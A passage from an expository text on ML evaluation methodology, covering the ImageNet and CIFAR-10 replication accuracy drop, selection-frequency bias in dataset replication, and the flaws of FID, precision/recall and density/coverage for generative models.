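$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_D)}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(L_D - L_{D'})}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{chance}}$$

S and S′ are the old and new test sets, drawn from the distributions D and D′ respectively. The adaptivity gap arises if researchers have tuned their models to the old test images over the years, and the distribution gap arises if the new procedure draws from a slightly different population.

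Chance can't explain the drop, because in 95% of cases it shifts accuracy on 10,000 images by no more than about one point. Tuning to the old test set is also an unlikely explanation. It should have inflated the scores of recent models most, so their lead should have shrunk on the new images. But the ranking hardly changed, and each extra point on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. Recht and colleagues could not rule out a form of tuning that inflates every score equally.

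That left the distribution gap, and a further experiment showed how sensitive it is to details. An image's *selection frequency* is the share of workers who agreed that it shows the stated class. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled candidates.

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original ImageNet frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
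| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets come from the same website and have correct labels, yet accuracy varies by 14 points across them. A test score for "ImageNet classes on Flickr" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule people used to choose the images.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the first set matched the original in its estimated selection frequencies but not its true ones, so the two sets need not have been equally easy. Recht and colleagues had estimated each frequency from about ten workers, so the estimates were noisy. Most candidates from Flickr had low true frequencies because nobody had filtered them yet. A Flickr candidate with seven votes out of ten was therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with the same votes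 to be a poor image that had scored well by chance.

Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching coins. One pile has rigged coins that always land heads, and the other has fair coins. Someone flips every fair coin ten times and keeps the few that land heads each time. On the recorded flips, these coins are identical to the rigged ones, so no analysis of those flips can tell them apart, but ten new flips would.

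In a simple model of the selection, true frequencies average 50% among the candidates and 60% in the original test set. With ten workers per image, the replica is a mixture of 71% from the intended distribution and 29% from the unfiltered one, so its average frequency is 57%. With 40 workers the intended share rises to 91%, but no finite number of workers brings it to 100%.

Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original test set and 80.7% for the replica, whereas the old votes had given 71% and 73%. After correcting for the difference, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The original votes are consistent with this estimate. When the researchers repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 to 14 points.

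Most of the apparent failure to generalize thus came from how it was measured. The remaining 3.6 points could come from tuning or from some other difference between the distributions. The comparison between CLIP and other models still stands, since it uses the same test for all of them, but it partly measures how well they handle harder images.

Even a perfect replication would show only that the procedure is repeatable. Both test sets come from Flickr and from the same few years, so complete agreement between them would not show that they represent the photographs classifiers are used on today.

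### Scores for generated images

Researchers also compare two samples when they judge an image generator, and here the usual measures work in a feature space. A trained network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the score compares the lists. The most common one is the *Fréchet inception distance*, or FID, which takes its features from Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet. If the features of the reference images have mean μ₁ and covariance matrix Σ₁, and those of the generated images have μ₂ and Σ₂, then

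$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

This would be a squared Wasserstein distance if both sets of features were normally distributed. With a single feature, it is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations.

Suppose one feature of the reference images is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 has an FID of 0.25, and so does one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The first makes images that are systematically off, while the second makes good images with too little variety. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, criticize FID for not distinguishing these two faults. FID can also be zero when the distributions differ. If a generator's feature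 is always 1 or −1, equally often, its mean and standard deviation match the reference, so its FID is zero.

*Precision* and *recall* separately measure how realistic and how varied the generated images are. A ball around each reference image extends to that image's k-th nearest neighbour among the reference images. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of reference images that fall inside at least one ball constructed the same way around the generated images.

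Naeem and colleagues showed that these scores can fail to show that two distributions are identical, and that a few odd images can distort them. For example, suppose the reference images have the feature values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 20, and each image's ball reaches to its nearest neighbour. The ball around 20 then extends from 3 to 37, so a generated image at 12 counts as realistic even though it is far from every real one. Naeem and colleagues proposed replacing the scores with *density* and *coverage*. Density counts how many balls a generated image falls into, so one stray ball has less influence. Coverage is the share of reference images whose ball contains at least one generated image, so a stray reference image can change it by only one image's share.

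The replacements have problems too. In *Position: All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, Räisä and colleagues (2025) collected simple checks that any measure of fidelity or diversity should pass, and defined passing precisely enough for a program to test it. Every measure they tested failed many of the checks. They advise people who use these measures to watch for the known flaws, and they call for better measures.

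Two further weaknesses concern bias and would remain even if the formulas were perfect. One is that the score reflects only the differences that the features record, whether or not those differences matter. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) examines how networks that turn images into features also pick up traces of compression and of the camera, and notes that mismatched compression can make evaluations misleading. A generator could therefore get a worse score because its images were saved in a different format.

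The other weakness is that the score depends on the reference set. A score close to zero means the generated images resemble the reference images, including their bias. If a reference set of faces is 90% women, a generator that produces 90% women will tend to score better than one that produces equal numbers of women and men, even if the target population is balanced. Generators do copy such biases. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate diffusion model on each of their three collections, and a classifier identified which collection a generated image's model had been trained on with 77.6% accuracy, nearly as high as for real images. Each model could have had a good FID against its own collection. Kim and colleagues avoided the problem by computing FID against the full unbiased set, which they had only because they had made the biased set from it.

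### What each measure can establish

Each of these measures relies on an assumption that we cannot confirm from the data used to compute the measure. The table lists what we can conclude from each measure if its assumption holds.

| Measure | What it can establish | Under which assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test set | The error on the source distribution | The split is random and the examples are independent |
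| Random reference sample | Proportions and errors on the target, within a known margin | The list covers the whole target, and the members drawn can be observed |
| Meng's identity | The correlation behind a known error, or the error that a supposed correlation would cause | The recorded values are correct, and so is the population average or the supposed correlation |
| Classifier between two data sets | That they differ, and by at least how much | Held-out examples are independent; finding a bias in content also requires removing processing traces |
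| Replicated test set | How far a score depends on details of collection | The matching doesn't rest on noisy measurements used twice |
| FID | That generated and reference features differ in mean or spread | The features record what matters, and the reference set represents the target |
| Precision and recall, density and coverage | Whether realism or variety is lacking | The same as for FID, and distances to neighbours are a good guide to similarity |
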